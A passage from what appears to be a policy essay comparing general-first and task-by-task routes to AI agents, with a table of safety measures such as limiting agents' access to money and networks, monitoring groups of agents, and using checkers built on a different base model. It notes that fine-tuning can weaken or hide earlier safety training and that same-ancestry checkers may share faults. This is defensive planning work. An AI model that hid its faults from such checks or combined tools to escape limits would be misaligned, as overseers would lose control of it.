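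This objection is strongest against voluntary restraint by one company. A law that applied to all companies in a country would remove much of the disadvantage there, though companies elsewhere could still build general agents. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as one system. If the law restricted each product separately, a customer could connect a dozen legal tools and get something much like the agent the law was meant to prevent.

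### Measures for both paths

Planners can start before they know which path will produce the more useful agents, because some measures help on both. Other measures depend heavily on how developers train their systems.

| Measure | Where it helps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test finished systems in the conditions of their work | Both | Any specialist may fail in ways that general tests miss |
| Limit access to money, networks and equipment | Both | This reduces the harm a faulty system can do, whatever its origin |
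| Monitor groups of agents and trace each one to an owner | Both, but especially task-by-task | Bounded systems can form a more capable whole |
| Inspect base models intensively before release | General-first | One inspection can protect many products |
| Record which products come from which base model | General-first | Firms can find and replace the affected products when a fault appears |
| Compare safety before and after fine-tuning | General-first | Adaptation can weaken or hide the results of earlier safety training |
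| Use checkers built on a different base model | Mainly general-first | A checker with the same ancestry may share the fault |
| Leave dangerous subjects out of a specialist's training | Mainly task-by-task | An adapted specialist may have learned them in pretraining |

The last of these measures is a reason for developers to disclose how they made a specialist model. A buyer may not be able to tell from an invoice model's output whether it was trained only for that task or adapted from a general model, but only an adapted model needs to be tested for what it learned before it was specialised.
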